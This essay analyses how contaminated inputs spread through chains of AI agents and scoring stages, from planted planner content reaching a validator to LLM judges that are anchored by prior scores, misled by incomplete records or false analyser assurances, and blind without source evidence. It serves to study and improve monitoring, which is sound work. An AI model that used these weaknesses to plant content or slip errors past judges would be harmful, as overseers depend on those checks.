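The familiar formula assumes a clean input (p₀ = 0), no correction (c = 0) and a 5% chance that each stage introduces contamination (e = 0.05). After four stages, the chance of contamination is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. For a single score that is already bad (p₀ = 1), with no new contamination (e = 0), the chance that the contamination survives four stages is (1 − c)⁴. Survival depends much less on the number of stages than on what they can correct. The chance is 100% if no stage corrects anything, and about 6% if each stage independently corrects half of the bad inputs it receives.

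### Four agents in sequence

Wang also tested a chain in which a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator worked in turn. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, filled all four roles, with separate instructions and a separate working context for each. Wang planted content only in the planner, so it had to reach later agents through messages, tool results or shared stored state. Five scenarios with 20 task variations each gave 100 runs per condition. A different LLM judged whether each agent's output had adopted the planted content.

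Without any protection, the planted content appeared in the planner's output in 40 runs, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75. This 1.9-fold increase from planner to validator is in the number of runs with contaminated output, not the size of a given error. In at least 35 runs, the validator's output was contaminated although the judge had found the planner's output clean. In those runs, the content presumably reached the validator through shared state or in a form that the judge did not recognise.

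All four agents showed contamination in 39 runs. The planner's output was contaminated in only 40 runs, so once the planner had written the content down, it almost always lasted to the end. In the equation above, c was close to zero for these runs, and e was well above zero because output could look clean even when the input was contaminated.

Wang then added a check at each boundary between agents that compared each output with trusted reference outputs before it was passed on. This reduced contaminated final outputs from 75 to none. At least one agent still showed contamination in 60 of the 100 runs, so the check stopped the spread without preventing the initial fault. The references came from before the injection, so the result is an upper bound on how well such a check could work. A payment company rarely has a known correct answer to compare with each new score. An anomaly detector with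 adjustable thresholds left 4 contaminated final outputs.

The planted content consisted of claims, preferences and instructions, and a model may follow an instruction such as "always recommend Python" more readily than it accepts a number. The 100 runs also came from five scenarios, so they were not 100 independent cases. The experiment is good evidence that contamination can pass between agents with separate contexts, but weak evidence of how often a wrong fraud score would spread this way.

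Contamination can decrease along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers between GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, and scored each answer for unsupported claims. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Each agent received the original question as well as the earlier answers, so it could check those answers against the question. The small loss of accuracy suggests that rewriting removed or altered some correct claims along with the unsupported ones.

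### Whether early errors do the most harm

Engineers often assume that early errors are the most dangerous because every later step depends on them. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this using GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They took correct step-by-step solutions, inserted one error into each, and had the model Qwen2.5-7B continue from that point. A numeric error changed a value slightly, while a symbolic error reversed an operation, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus.

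On four-step problems, the model's normal accuracy was 95.75%. A numeric error at step 2 lowered it by 14.64 percentage points, one at step 3 by 29.56 points, and one at step 4 by 51.69 points. Symbolic errors in three-step problems also lowered accuracy more when they came later, by 17.91 points at step 2 and 56.78 points at step 3. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern late-stage fragility and use it to justify ASCoT, a method that checks later steps more closely.

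The paper's appendix, however, reports losses from numeric errors that vary much less by step: 59.92 points at step 2, 60.47 at step 3 and 61.70 at step 4. Both sets of figures put the largest loss at the end, but the gap is less than two points in the appendix and 37 in the other set. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment gives reason to doubt that early errors always do the most harm, but it doesn't establish how much worse late ones are.

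In the steeper figures, each additional step after the error removed roughly half of the damage, as though c in the equation above were between 0.4 and 0.5. The original problem stayed in the model's context, so later steps could return to it and recalculate, which could explain these figures if they are right. An error in the last step left little opportunity for this correction. The researchers add that the model becomes more committed to its line of reasoning as it proceeds, and they present their finding as a refinement of the older view.

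An early error can do more total harm than a late one when one output feeds many decisions. Suppose a bad fraud score enters five separate decisions, and later stages have a 50% chance of correcting each one. On average, the score produces 2.5 wrong decisions. A mistake in a single final approval is more dangerous for that decision because no later stage can correct it, but it produces only one wrong decision.

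The one advantage of an early error is that later stages may correct it, but they need access to the evidence to do so. A judge that has the delivery address and purchase history might go back to them and correct a bad fraud score, much as the model returned to the mathematics problem. If it receives only the score, or features it cannot interpret, it has no basis for a correction, and an extra stage would give the error more places to spread without making repair more likely.

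### Feedback loops

In all the chains above, an error travels forwards until it reaches a decision. In a feedback loop, a later output becomes an input to an earlier stage. Suppose the fraud model treats a customer's previous high score as a warning sign, so that a fraction r of any error in one order's score carries over to the next. If a persistent bug also adds δ points each time, the error xₜ in the score of order t follows

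$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t + \delta \qquad \text{and, for } 0 \le r < 1, \text{ approaches} \qquad \frac{\delta}{1-r}$$

With δ = 10 and r = 0.5, the error is 10 points on the first order, 15 on the second and 17.5 on the third, and it settles near 20. With Stripe's threshold of 75, the bug at first blocks payments whose correct score is 65 or more, and eventually those whose correct score is 55 or more. If the bug occurs only once, the error falls from 10 to 5 and then to 2.5. If the bug persists and r is 1 or more, the error grows until the score reaches the limit of the scale.

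*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, simulates this effect in primary health care. Its five AI tools handle scheduling, clinical notes, billing codes, bills and referrals for 1,000 synthetic patients. The paper measures the combined error with a ratio that equals 1 when the tools' errors simply add up and exceeds 1 when they grow faster than that.

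The tools for clinical notes and billing codes together produced 0.503 times the error that simple addition would predict, which indicates that some of their errors cancelled. Without a loop, all five tools together produced 1.009 times the predicted error. When the simulation fed the referral tool's output back into scheduling, that figure rose to 2.245.

Some of the inputs come from published research, including a 28% error rate for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. But the amplification follows from the assumption that referral errors return to the scheduling tool, and its size depends on how strongly they do. The interval around the result, 2.032 to 2.486, reflects only variation between simulation runs, not the possibility that real clinics are connected differently. A clinic whose staff correct referrals before the scheduler uses them might have a much weaker loop, or none.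 The paper's advice to "govern the loop, not the tool" is a sensible reminder to look for loops, but someone would have to measure a working clinic before relying on the figure of 2.245.

A follow-up simulation, *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), reports that 1% errors repeated over 100 feedback cycles produced a total error of 2.94, compared with 0.39 for a single 10% error without feedback. Part of that difference comes from repetition alone, since a hundred 1% errors add up to more than one 10% error even without amplification.

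## Whether a later stage can detect a contaminated score

A judge that receives only a score of 82 for the headphones order cannot determine whether a bug or a working model produced it, because the input is identical in both cases. A larger model or longer reasoning would not help.

### The limit in principle

Information theory expresses this limit as the data-processing inequality: processing a signal cannot add information about where the signal came from. Let C be whether the score is contaminated, S the score and J the judge's verdict. If the judge learns about the case only through S, then

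$$I(C;J) \le I(C;S)$$

Here I(C;S), the mutual information between C and S, measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is above zero if, for example, the bug always returns 82 and a working model rarely does. Every 82 is then suspect, though the judge still can't tell the false ones from the valid ones. If contaminated scores have the same mix of values as valid scores, I(C;S) is zero and the judge can only guess.

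Further evidence E about the case raises the limit:

$$I(C;S,E) = I(C;S) + I(C;E \mid S)$$

The last term measures what the evidence adds for a judge that already knows the score. Suppose a bug overwrites the scores of a random 1% of orders with 82. A working model gives 82 to 0.1% of orders going to an address the customer has used before and to 4% of orders going to a new address, and the two kinds of order are equally common. A judge that sees only a score of 82 should estimate a 33% chance of contamination. If it also sees the address, the estimate should be 91% for a familiar address and 20% for a new one. The address helps only in combination with the score, because valid scores depend on the address but the bug does not.

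E can include a second score from an independent model, the date stored with the score, the scores of other orders and the eventual outcome. It can also include anything relevant that a model learned in training, such as a large company's revenue. The inequality sets only an upper limit, so a judge may have the evidence and still fail to use it.

### How errors become harder to find along a chain

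If each stage in a chain passes on only its own output, later stages cannot recover information about the original case that an earlier stage dropped. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied this loss in four LLM agents that together write a financial report. A researcher agent, the only one that sees the company's official filings, extracts figures from them, and an analyst calculates changes and ratios from those figures. A writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks that the prose is consistent.

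All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of financial questions with known answers, and inserted 346 errors into the researcher's output. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then searched each agent's output for the errors in two ways. GPT-4o acted as an auditor and looked for suspicious claims without any source. A simple program compared the numbers with reference data, including the correct answers and the researcher's original output.

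| Output examined | GPT-4o found | Number-matching program found | At least one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculated ones. In the paper's example, the researcher reports costs of $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3%, and the writer blames the rise on supply-chain problems. Someone checking the final report would have to work backwards through the calculation to find the mistake.

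Singh and Pawar describe this loss as nearly irreversible, but their counts include thirty exceptions, which were errors that both methods missed at one stage but that turned up at a later one.

The fall in detection from 72.0% to 50.9% may also overstate how well the errors were hidden, because some wrong figures may have dropped out of the report. In a later experiment with no checks, only 60.7% of the wrong figures were still in the final text, because the agents had omitted, altered or corrected the rest. The detection rates in the table are shares of all 346 errors at every stage. If the first pipeline dropped the same share of figures, GPT-4o's 50.9% would be about 84% of those still present. This is only a rough estimate, because the later experiment used a different model and a calculation can stay in the text after the wrong figure it was based on is gone.

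### Plausible and implausible errors

Without a source, a model is more likely to notice a wrong value if it looks odd. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's output, where the errors were easiest to see, to four more models. The models found 71% to 98% of the altered percentages, but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A cost that is 13% too high is still believable for a large manufacturer.

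The weakest model, Llama 3 70B, detected 51.4% of all errors, and the strongest, Qwen3.5-397B, detected 87.0%. The higher figure is only the best result among the models tested, although Singh and Pawar call it a structural ceiling. A model that has memorized more companies' accounts, or is better at detecting when one figure doesn't fit the others, could exceed it. Neither ability helps with a fraud score that arrives without other data, because a score of 82 is as plausible as a score of 12.

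### What the gates did and did not test

In the later experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash and varied the position of a number-matching program. Without the program, 60.7% of the errors survived in the final report. The share was 58.4% when the program ran once, after the last agent, and 16.2% when it ran at every hand-off and passed corrections to the next agent. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a pipeline includes it.

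The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The check at the end could detect an error, but no agent came after it to correct the report, so it could not have reduced error survival. The 2.3-point difference from no check presumably reflects variation between runs. A fairer test would let the end check return the report for correction. It might have caught many errors, since the similar program in the first experiment still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output.

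The gates also compared figures with reference values, which were similar to the trusted outputs in Wang's four-agent test. These values were unusually good evidence, the E in the inequality. A shop that wants to check a fraud score has no list of correct scores to compare it with.

Adding gates contributed little, because they tended to miss the same errors. The gate after the researcher flagged 75.4% of the 346 errors, the gate after the analyst 51.7% and the gate after the writer 10.7%. If their misses had been independent, together they would have caught

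$$1 - (0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893) \approx 0.89$$

or about 89%. They actually caught 76.9%. The first gate missed 85 errors, and the other two found only about five of them. This is unsurprising, because all three gates ran the same program and would have had trouble with the same rounded or reformatted numbers.

Singh and Pawar also infer that 89.3% of errors escape at the last gate, because it flagged only 10.7% of the wrong figures. But only 24.6% of the wrong figures were still in the text by then, partly because the earlier gates had removed many. The last gate therefore flagged roughly two in five of the errors it could have found. Checking raw figures early still makes sense because they are easier to compare with a source, but the experiment leaves the value of early checks uncertain.

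A monitor without sources can also rate the worse output higher. An evaluator gave reports from the gated pipeline 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 for reports with an end check. Yet 96 of the 140 gated reports were free of the inserted errors, compared with 28 of those with an end check. In 87 cases, a gate had removed a wrong figure but the next agent had failed to supply the right one, and the evaluator could detect the gap but not the error it replaced. Chance may account for part of the difference in ratings, because reports with no check scored 4.16 and the end check could not have improved the reports.

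### Judges with and without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave the same judges the same text with and without its source. In one example, a system had retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the cost could not be determined. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of prices.

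Kumar and colleagues measured how much seeing the source document helps a judge, using 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document mattered far more than the choice of model, even though Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini. Kumar and colleagues explain this with the data-processing inequality, but they caution that three similar scores don't establish a limit for every judge.

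On news summaries, giving Gemini the article helped only by reducing false alarms. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. A monitor that flags almost everything has a high detection rate, but its alerts carry little information about which sentences are faulty. With the article, Gemini flagged 31% of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of the faulty ones than before.

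False alarms can also do damage if another system acts on them. In one test, two small models wrote answers to follow a set of instructions, and a judge that could not see those instructions criticised the answers. After the models revised their answers in response, the share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. Asking the models to revise without giving them any criticism raised it to 87%.

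The evidence can be incomplete as long as it is relevant. On question-answering tasks, giving the judge an unrelated document of similar length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. In another test, using only the sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the source, preserved 98% of the detection achieved with the full source. A pipeline might therefore pass on a small, well-chosen part of a case file instead of all of it.

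Some of these results are less secure than others. In one collection, showing the judge the source raised detection from 65% to 91% when another model matched the judge's complaints to known errors, but lowered it from 95% to 92% under a stricter rule based on quoted text. The LLM-AggreFact result doesn't depend on such matching. Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Hosho, recorded detailed predictions before their experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the numerical target. The broad advantage of seeing the source was among the predictions that held up best.

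### When an incomplete record hides a fault

On long summaries, giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, so access to evidence doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested a case where the evidence conflicts with an official-looking record. They used the RFC series, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet. A newer RFC sometimes replaces an older one, and the publisher's index lists the replacements.

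Each judge assessed an answer that cited an outdated RFC. It saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents and, in most conditions, a line from the record giving the old document's status. Shah and colleagues removed 24 of 48 replacements from the record, so the status line listed those 24 outdated documents as "in force". That status is a contaminated verdict because it treats a missing entry as a pass, as the Veterans Affairs system did with a missing eligibility check. The table shows how many of the 24 faulty answers each judge caught by recognising that the document was outdated.

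| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with the documents alone, and most of the misses were approvals with no objection. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not restore their performance. With a complete record, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, as a simple lookup would. A designer who tested the judges only with correct records could have concluded that they were verifying the citations.

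The warning helped three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 RFCs that a newer document had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly labeled 8 of them outdated when it had only the documents, none when it also had the damaged record, and 8 again when that record carried a warning. It seems to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing one against the other.

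Shah and colleagues then let the judges report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, which suggests that it can detect a conflict and still approve the answer if the format gives it no way to report it. No other judge reported more than three.

Trusting a record that looks official is reasonable, and here it prevented false alarms. With only 24 faults in each condition, the figures are too imprecise to rank the judges, but all four also did worse when the researchers removed a different random selection of entries. Similarly, a judge might recognise the headphones order as suspicious from its details, yet approve it because a faulty score of 12 accompanied them.

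### Comparing whole batches of scores

A monitor that examines many orders together can compare their scores, which a judge of one order cannot do. If a bug returns 82 for every order in a day, the error is immediately obvious in a chart of that day's scores. Lenders often reduce such a chart to one number, the population stability index (PSI). *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the PSI as the most widely used measure of its kind.

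To calculate it, the monitor divides the scores into k bins. Let qⱼ be the share of cases expected in bin j, based on a period when the system worked, and Pⱼ the share observed now. Then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

The index is zero when the shares match and rises as they diverge. Suppose there are five bins, each expected to hold 20% of payments, and a fault moves 10 percentage points of payments from one bin to another. Those bins now hold 10% and 30%, so

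$$\text{PSI} = (-0.10)\ln 0.5 + (0.10)\ln 1.5 \approx 0.11$$

If the fault moves only 3 percentage points, the bins hold 17% and 23%, and the index is about 0.009. The index falls this steeply because, for small shifts, it is roughly proportional to the square of the share of cases that move.

Analysts disagree about how large a value should cause concern. Du Pisanie and colleagues cite a rule that treats values below 0.1 as no substantial change and values of 0.25 or more as a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures of data quality in medical AI, uses 0.1 and 0.2. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) uses 0.02 and 0.10. A value of 0.11 is therefore a small change under the first two rules and a significant one under the third. A value of 0.009 falls below all of these thresholds, but in a week of 10,000 payments it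 could mean that 300 had moved to the wrong bin.

Fixed cut-offs also don't adjust for the number of cases. By the usual statistical approximation, if the shop has 10,000 payments a week, chance alone would push the index above about 0.001 in one week out of 20. A value of 0.009 is then strong evidence of a change. With 100 payments a week, chance would push the index above about 0.095 just as often.

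Basing alarms on statistical significance solves this problem, but with large samples it also flags trivial changes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test gives a clear alarm, though few analysts would consider the change important. A large company that used such tests would have to investigate many harmless shifts.

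Even with a well-chosen cut-off, the index cannot distinguish a fault from a genuine change, such as riskier orders during a holiday sale. It also misses errors that leave the overall distribution of scores unchanged. If a program swaps scores between customers, the index stays at zero even if every score is attached to the wrong person. At Equifax, where the fault raised some scores and lowered others, some of the changes may have cancelled out in the overall distribution. Calculating the index separately for each server or model version makes a fault confined to one of them easier to spot, but each extra calculation adds another chance of a false alarm.

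### Outcomes that the monitor never sees

Outcomes can reveal errors that do not show in the distribution of scores, but only for approved payments, since a blocked payment leaves no outcome to check. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases receive a label, or known outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017 and notes that medicine had studied a similar problem, verification bias, for decades. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients who look ill, they cannot easily count the ill patients they did not suspect. Courts face the same difficulty with bail because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, detaining a defendant before trial prevents anyone from observing what that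 person would have done if released.

The missing outcomes make some faults much harder to detect than others. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 payments a week, blocks 500 and approves 9,500, of which 95 prove fraudulent. The fraud rate among approved payments is 1.0%. If a bug raises some scores and the shop blocks 150 more payments, all legitimate, it approves 9,350 with the same 95 frauds, and the rate still rounds to 1.0%. If a bug instead lowers some scores and lets 150 more frauds through, the rate rises to 2.5% once customers dispute the payments.

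A monitor that tracks only the outcomes of approved payments would detect the wrongful approvals but not the wrongful refusals. It could also count refusals, which rise from 500 to 650 in the first case, but a real increase in attempted fraud would also raise that count.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example of the problem. A model accepts only one of two types of applicant, and every accepted applicant has a good outcome. The data therefore contain only successes, whatever would have happened to the applicants it refused. Training another model on those data would not reveal the missing outcomes.

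*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that selective labels alone do not determine a model's average error across all cases. Two groups of customers could have identical outcomes on approved orders even if they would have had completely different outcomes on blocked ones. To estimate the missing outcomes, analysts often assume that blocked orders would have turned out like approved orders with the same recorded facts. That assumption is reasonable if the decision depended only on those facts and the shop approved some similar orders, but it does not help with a type of order that the shop always blocks.

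Selective labels can also make a sound model look faulty. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated monitoring for medical models whose alerts affected which outcomes staff could later observe. Judged only on the observed outcomes, the models appeared up to 20% worse at separating patients by risk, perhaps enough for a team to abandon a useful model. The proposed remedy is to add some randomness to the alerts and weight the observed outcomes so that they represent all the patients.

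The shop could do something similar by approving a random one in 50 of the payments it would normally block, then counting each outcome 50 times. In the week when the bug blocks 650 payments, this would release about 13, including roughly three legitimate payments blocked because of the bug. Three is too few to distinguish the bug from the fraud model's ordinary mistakes, and the shop would also pay for any frauds it released. Stripe's experiments across its network can collect far more outcomes, but they may not reveal a fault that affects only one merchant.

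## Whether a later stage can discount a score it has seen

A judge can notice a problem with a score and still base its verdict on that score. In the test by Shah and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported many of the conflicts between the incomplete record and the documents, but it never concluded in those cases that the cited document had been replaced. It detected a problem but did not discount the record by giving it less weight, or none, in the verdict.

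The reverse is also possible. A judge that knows some scores are wrong, but not which ones, can give all of them less weight.

### The correct discount

A score's strength as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that score for a bad case divided by its chance for a good one. Suppose a working fraud model gives a high score, meaning 75 or more, to half of fraudulent payments (a = 0.5) and to 5% of legitimate ones (b = 0.05). The ratio is 10, so a high score multiplies the odds of fraud by 10. If the other evidence about the headphones order implies a 20% chance of fraud, or odds of 1 to 4, a high score raises the odds to 10 to 4, or a 71% chance. This assumes that the score doesn't simply repeat the other evidence.

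Now suppose that a fault contaminates a fraction q of all scores, and that a contaminated score is high with probability r whether or not the payment is fraudulent. A fraudulent payment can get a high score from the working model, with probability (1 − q)a, or from the fault, with probability qr. The same holds for a legitimate payment with b in place of a, so the likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{(1-q)\,a + q\,r}{(1-q)\,b + q\,r}$$

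With r = 0.5, the ratio falls from 10 to about 5.3 when 10% of scores are contaminated, and to about 1.8 when half are. The chance that the headphones order is fraudulent falls from 71% to 57% and then to 31%. A shop that declines payments when fraud is more likely than not should still decline the order at 10% contamination but approve it at 50%.

When 10% of scores are contaminated, a high score loses almost half its strength as evidence. A working model rarely gives legitimate payments high scores, so the contamination causes more than half of the high scores those payments receive.

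The right discount also depends on which values the fault produces. If only 1% of contaminated scores are high, the ratio at q = 0.1 is 9.8, and the judge can treat a high score almost as before. If the bug always returns 82, the ratio is 3.8. The formula assumes that contamination affects fraudulent and legitimate payments equally, but an attacker would lower the scores of fraudulent payments only. Low scores would then be weaker evidence that a payment is legitimate, while high scores would keep most of their value as evidence of fraud.

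### Why the contamination rate is rarely known

A designer can estimate a and b from past payments, but q is much harder. Companies usually count contaminated scores after finding a fault, as Equifax did, so the count leaves out scores contaminated by faults that nobody has found. Payment outcomes are little help when payments are blocked, because a blocked payment has no outcome.

The rate also changes over time. If a bug contaminates every score for three days in a 30-day month, q averages 0.1 for the month but is 0 on 27 days and 1 on the other three. A judge that uses the discounted ratio of 5.3 every day gives the score too little weight on the 27 good days and too much on the three bad ones, but it can't do better unless it can tell the days apart. A monitor that detected the fault could set q to 1 for those days, and the judge would then ignore the score.

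Once someone supplies the numbers, a conventional program can apply the formula exactly. An LLM judge usually gets the score without an error rate, and only experiments can show how much weight it gives a doubtful score.

### How an earlier score shifts a judge's rating

Researchers at the messaging company Infobip ran the largest of these experiments, described in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They asked eight models to rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counted as acceptable. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. Each judge rated every text under three conditions:

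- with no information about earlier attempts
- with a note that the text was a revision
- with that note, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score"

The researchers drew the prior score at random from values below 4, so it carried no information about the text. They did not tell the judges that the score was random. They repeated each combination 100 times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 gave usable scores. The table compares the third condition with the first.

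| Judge | Average change in rating | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval for the change in rating was below zero, though only narrowly for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. The small increases in acceptance for the two larger Llama models could be due to chance. Claude's average is imprecise (interval −1.14 to −0.25) because its response varied so much from text to text. Size did not predict resistance within the Llama family.

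These averages do not show whether a lower prior score pulled the rating down further. On one creative-writing text where GPT-4.1 shifted strongly, its average rating was 5.00 with no earlier information, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score. The first digit of the rating changed from probably 5 to almost certainly 4, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary of relativity, GPT-4.1's rating rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score. A model of anchoring in which the judge mixes its own rating with the earlier one in fixed proportions fits the summary better than the creative text. On the creative text, the presence of a rejected attempt seems to have mattered more than its score.

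The experiment does not show that the prior score caused the whole shift. The third condition added an attempt number and changed the layout of the prompt, and no condition replaced the prior score with an irrelevant number. The researchers tested only scores below the acceptance threshold, so the results do not show that a high prior score would raise ratings. The repetitions make the averages precise for these 20 texts, but other texts might give different averages.

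### Wrong labels in a compliance check

The same researchers tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The system's original classifier, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 gave the correct label for 21.6% of the 222 cases the classifier got wrong when it did not see the classifier's label, and for 11.3% when it did. Seeing the wrong label therefore cut the number of correct labels by about half. But even without seeing that label, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the classifier in 65.8% of these cases, so anchoring explains only a small part of the errors that remained.

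The researchers took the 219 cases that the classifier had labelled correctly, randomly assigned each a wrong label, and showed that label to GPT-4.1 as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 cases it had judged correctly on its own, 17 (10.2%) changed to the assigned wrong label. A contaminated label can therefore introduce an error that the later stage would not have made on its own, as well as preserve an earlier one.

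### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The Infobip researchers tried two ways to stop a judge from giving an earlier score too much weight. The first was a warning that metadata "MUST NOT influence your judgment". The second was step-by-step reasoning, in which the judge had to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a rating. They tested both on GPT-4.1, using the relativity summary for numerical ratings and the 219 correctly classified compliance cases for labels.

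| Instruction | Rating without and with a prior score | Accuracy without and with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 4.25 → 3.82 | 76.3% → 68.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 → 3.83 | 68.0% → 62.6% |
| Warning | 4.50 → 4.04 | 74.4% → 74.4% |

On the summary, the prior score lowered the rating by 0.43 points with the standard prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 with the warning. The warning raised the rating by about as much without a prior score as with one, so it did not reduce this effect. A designer who looked only at the ratings with a prior score would have thought it did, because their average rose from 3.82 to 4.04 and crossed the acceptance threshold. The warning did stop the rating from following the value of the prior score, so a 1.0 and a 3.9 had the same effect.

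With the warning, accuracy on the compliance cases did not fall on average, although the interval runs from a 5.0-point loss to a 4.6-point gain. Seven of 163 correct judgements still changed to the assigned wrong label. The warning worked less well on the classifier's own errors, where GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% without the label and 22.5% with it. Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 disagree with the classifier more often in both groups, which raised accuracy where the classifier was wrong and lowered it where the classifier was right. Even with this reasoning, seeing a wrong label made GPT-4.1's answers worse.

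The numerical test used one model and one text, so either remedy might still work elsewhere. But earlier research also casts doubt on simple instructions. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked three models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) 62 questions with numerical answers, such as the temperature in Ottawa on a coming Sunday. One version of that question included a prediction of 60°F from a player of a forecasting game, and another included one of 76°F. The higher hint produced the higher answer in all but 11 of 162 comparisons. Telling the models to ignore the hint, reason step by step or reflect on their answer was not enough to remove the effect. Lou and Sun recommend giving a model hints from several angles so that no single one dominates.

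Reasoning worked better in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), where it reduced anchoring more than the other remedies tested, though no remedy eliminated the effect. Models built for reasoning were the least affected. The difference from the Infobip result may come from the task. Reasoning can help when a model can work out a number for itself, but a rating of writing quality can't be calculated that way.

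The content of a warning may also matter. In Shah and colleagues' test, the warning that helped three of the four judges was about a specific defect, that the record might omit replacements, and the judges had the documents they needed to check for omissions. The Infobip warning was an instruction to the judge to disregard a whole block of information, and it included no reason to think the information was wrong.

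### False assurances and false alarms

A false score can make a case look safer or more dangerous than it is, and judges may not treat the two errors alike. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* with LLMs that audit code for security flaws. Each audit included notes from an automatic code analyser. For functions with a real flaw, some notes contained a false assurance, such as a claim that line 12 checks a value when it does not. For functions whose flaw a programmer had fixed, some notes contained a false alarm that the check was missing. Liu and Gao compared both with true notes about the same operations, so that the truth of the note was the main difference.

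With false assurances, deepseek-chat found 64% of the flawed functions, compared with 75% when the notes were true. Four of seven other models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven model configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

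When a separate request asked deepseek-chat only to verify each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms, and wrongly refuted 2% of true assurances. Its weakness during the audit was largely that it didn't verify assurances, although proving that a check is absent may also be somewhat harder than finding one that exists.

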